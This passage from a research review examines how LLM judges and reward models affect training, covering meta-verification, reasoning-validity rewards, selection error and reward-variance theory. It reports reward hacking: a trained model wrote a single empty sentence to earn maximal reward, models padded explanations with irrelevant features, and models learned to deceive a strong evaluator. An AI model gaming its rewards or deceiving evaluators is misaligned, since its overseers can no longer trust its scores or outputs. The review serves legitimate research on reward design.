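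The reasons can therefore improve while the accuracy of the verdicts stays the same. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier rates highly. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after the change would be stronger evidence.

Checking a reported problem is easier than searching a whole proof for one, so Shao and colleagues used such checks to label new proofs automatically. They had the verifier analyze each proof many times and had several meta-verification runs vote on each analysis that reported a problem. If the votes upheld enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training.

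The verifier also supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. Expert graders found that this model, given a great deal of computation at inference, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that a judge trained partly on its reasons can support strong results, but the contribution of meta-verification is unclear because Shao and colleagues report no proof writer trained without it.

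### Models trained with each kind of judge

Binghai Wang and colleagues used their two larger judges to train copies of one language model, then tested the copies on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge grades responses to demanding requests.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with either judge | 12.61 | 41.12 |
| With the verdict-only judge | 19.10 | 62.00 |
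| With the judge also trained on reasons | 21.22 | 69.08 |

The seven-point difference in creative writing is well outside the confidence intervals, while the intervals for hard prompts overlap. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain conditions, such as a strict word limit, that a verdict-only judge doesn't check carefully. But the judge with better reasons was also more accurate on JudgeBench, so its advantage might come from that accuracy. The model trained with the verdict-only judge still improved greatly.

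Zongqi Wang and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, because their two judges differed in accuracy as well as in the quality of their critiques. In head-to-head comparisons on Arena Hard v2, the model trained with the better judge won 52.33% of the time and lost 39.41%, with the rest tied. It also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the wins. The margin ranged from about 5.5 points when Qwen3-Max-Thinking graded the answers to 23 when Gemini 3 Pro did.

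These judges differed most when the researchers used them to choose among programs, which can be tested by running them. Without a judge, 77.13% of the programs were correct. When the number of candidates increased from two to eight, the share of correct choices fell from 76.30% to 75.00% with the verdict-only judge and rose from 76.95% to 85.98% with the other judge. On mathematics problems, both judges helped, and their scores with eight candidates were less than two points apart.

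### Rewarding a valid solution instead of a right answer

During training, the reasoning of the model being trained can matter too. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solution that calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 using the formula for the circumference, 2πr. The answer, 4π, is right only because the formulas for area and circumference give the same number when the radius is 2. A reward based on the answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

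Xiangfeng Wang and colleagues trained two models on such problems, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. One version of the training rewarded any solution with the right final answer, while the other also required the judge to find the reasoning sound. Over seven tests, the stricter reward raised the smaller model's average from 37.12 to 41.70 and the larger model's from 43.15 to 47.07. The tests score answers rather than reasoning, so penalizing flawed solutions apparently made the models better at reaching right answers too. The one large exception was SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, on which the larger model's score fell from 41.26 to 31.60.

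They then repeated the stricter training with five different judges. The results correlated closely with the judges' accuracy at deciding whether the answer and the reasoning were both valid, with an R² of 0.937 for the smaller model and 0.920 for the larger one. For accuracy on the final answer alone, the R² calculated from the published scores is only about 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one. Five judges are too few for a firm conclusion about that difference.

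CompassVerifier-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both judged the final answer correctly about 89% of the time, but CompassVerifier-32B caught only 4.66% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, while GPT-OSS-20B caught 36.83%. The smaller model averaged 34.17 after training with CompassVerifier-32B as the judge and 41.26 with GPT-OSS-20B.

This is good evidence that accuracy at checking answers can hide a weakness that matters in training. It isn't evidence about the localization gap, because the judges only had to classify the reasoning as sound or unsound. A judge could give the right verdict on the circle problem without identifying the wrong formula. The two judges also differ in design, since CompassVerifier-32B is a specialized answer checker and GPT-OSS-20B is a general reasoning model.

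### High rewards for empty solutions

A judge that locates errors well can still fail badly as a source of rewards. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. They tried two judges, both process reward models, each as the only source of reward.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the Skywork series, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of problems solved never passed 4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions to problems from the next year's competition, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it can't reflect much real progress because accuracy stayed low.

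The other judge was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which correctly locates the error in more than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and the model's accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a judge that was better at locating errors wouldn't have helped. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score, which made it safest to make no claims. The judge checked whether a solution contained mistakes, but the researchers wanted one that solved the problem.

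A more direct attack on the same judge had failed. Tiwari and colleagues had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the smaller Skywork judge's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but the search produced no increase for the Qwen judge, even though ordinary training later exposed a weakness in it.

The experiment is an extreme test because the small model could rarely solve these problems, so it gave the judges few correct solutions to reward. A program that checked the final answer would also have stopped the empty solutions immediately. We can't tell from these results how often the same failure would occur when a model can solve many of its training problems.

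### Measuring damage against an exact standard

Most studies have to judge a trained model by another imperfect measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task in which a program can calculate exactly which reasons are correct. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the level of authorization. There are only 124,416 combinations, so the program can work out which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain the decision by citing those features.

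Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1 but its precision is 3/8, so its F1 score is about 0.55. A judge that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives it the maximum score. The model can therefore earn a high reward by citing nearly every feature.

Before training, the researchers measured each judge's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. Ties count as half an error. They then trained the model against each judge and scored the results by the exact standard. The untrained model scored 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

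| What the judge rewards | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact standard | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Only the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Citing enough features | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact standard, misreading 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| The exact standard, with an LLM reading the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

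The judge that rewarded citing enough features had a much lower selection error than the one that checked only the decision, but it did more damage. Every explanation in a group usually gave the right decision, so the decision-only judge gave them all the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. A judge's mistakes can push a model in the wrong direction only when the judge rewards some answers more than others.

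Arunkumar and colleagues combined these factors in a rough formula. Let s be the selection error and u the share of training steps in which the rewards differ. Then

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is how far the true score falls below the score from training on the exact standard. They estimated β as 1.81 for judges that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for judges that underrate them. Overrating is worse because it can reward a bad habit, such as padding, that the model then strengthens. For the first run with the judge that rewarded citing enough features, an s of 0.208 and a u of 0.55 give predicted damage of about 0.21, close to the actual 0.20.

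The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, and its numbers didn't hold up in ten runs with different software and settings. The judge that rewarded citing enough features did damage in all ten, but the amount ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Overrating again tended to do more harm.

The results show that a selection test can reveal problems before training if it includes the kind of answer that training will encourage. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in their test. If they had tested only short, natural ones, the judge that ignored padding could have looked much better. The LLM in the last row initially rated explanations too highly but ranked them well, and it did no measurable harm in its one run. None of these judges had to locate an error, so the experiment doesn't test the localization gap.

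### Why accuracy alone can't settle a judge's value

Two reward models can rank every pair correctly and still differ greatly in how fast the model being trained learns from them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the model being trained is likely to write.

Suppose a model writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a selection accuracy of 100%, but the variance of the scores is 0.0001 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Razin and colleagues show that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The variances here differ by a factor of 1,600, so this lower bound is about 12 times higher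 for the first reward model. Multiplying all its scores by a constant may not fix this in practice, because the reward model may already give extreme scores to answers that the model being trained rarely writes.

They also prove that a very inaccurate reward model can train a language model better than a more accurate one can. For example, a reward model might give the best of 100 possible answers a high score and the other 99 nearly equal scores, in exactly the wrong order. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs correctly, or 2%, but training can still move a model quickly toward the best answer. This part of the proof simplifies the language model to a table with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters also showed that variance matters.

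The best reward model can therefore depend on the model being trained. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, likewise found that a judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicted which training runs would exploit its weaknesses. However, in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) compared 12 combinations of judge and trained model and found that judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With so few combinations, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its advantage over the model it was judging.

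A short trial run can also mislead. When Liu and colleagues trained models against reasoning judges, the scores from the strong model used as the ground truth rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These models eventually learned to deceive the strong model, but an evaluator who stopped early would have seen little sign of it.

### Whether the gap itself predicts failure

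None of these studies shows that the localization gap predicts failure in training when judges have equal selection accuracy. Shao and colleagues had two judges suited to testing this, which scored proofs equally accurately but received different ratings for their analyses. They report no comparison of models trained with each judge.

Lai and colleagues come closest, although they measured whether judges gave the reference reason for a preference, not whether judges located an error. They compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose selection accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When RRM-32B chose correctly, it was much less likely than Qwen3-14B to give the reference reason. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The rewards rose both times, but the trained model's average score on other tests collapsed with RRM-32B and kept improving with Qwen3-14B.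 The judges also differ in size and training, so their reasons may not be the cause of this difference in scores.

A better comparison uses three versions of one 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the average score on eight tests for the model trained with each version.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Correct choices without the reference reason, HelpSteer3 | Trained model's average |
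|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.9% | 82.7% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 89.2% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 89.8% | 34.6% | 59.7 |

Verdict-only training raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 6.5 points, but the model trained with that judge did slightly worse than the one trained with the original. A judge also trained on reasons was almost exactly as accurate as the verdict-only judge, and the model trained with it scored 2.1 points higher. We would expect this if better reasons help at equal accuracy, but the advantage is modest, and the model trained with the verdict-only judge did better on two of the eight tests. The judges may also have differed in how widely they spread their rewards, and Razin and colleagues' argument suggests that this could matter by itself.

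Lai and colleagues report that selection accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained models' average scores, depending on the benchmark. The share of pairs on which the judge was right and also gave the reference reason correlated much more strongly with those scores, at 0.92 to 0.96.

Much of that contrast comes from a single judge. The published figures fit a set of seven judges that includes RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a very bad model when used for training. Without it, the correlations for accuracy rise to between 0.65 and 0.81, and those for accuracy with the right reasons fall to between 0.81 and 0.92. The correlation is still higher for accuracy with the right reasons on all three benchmarks, but six judges are too few to establish a difference of that size. None of those six caused a collapse, and even the model trained with the 8-billion-parameter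 verdict-only judge improved from 53.9 to 57.6.
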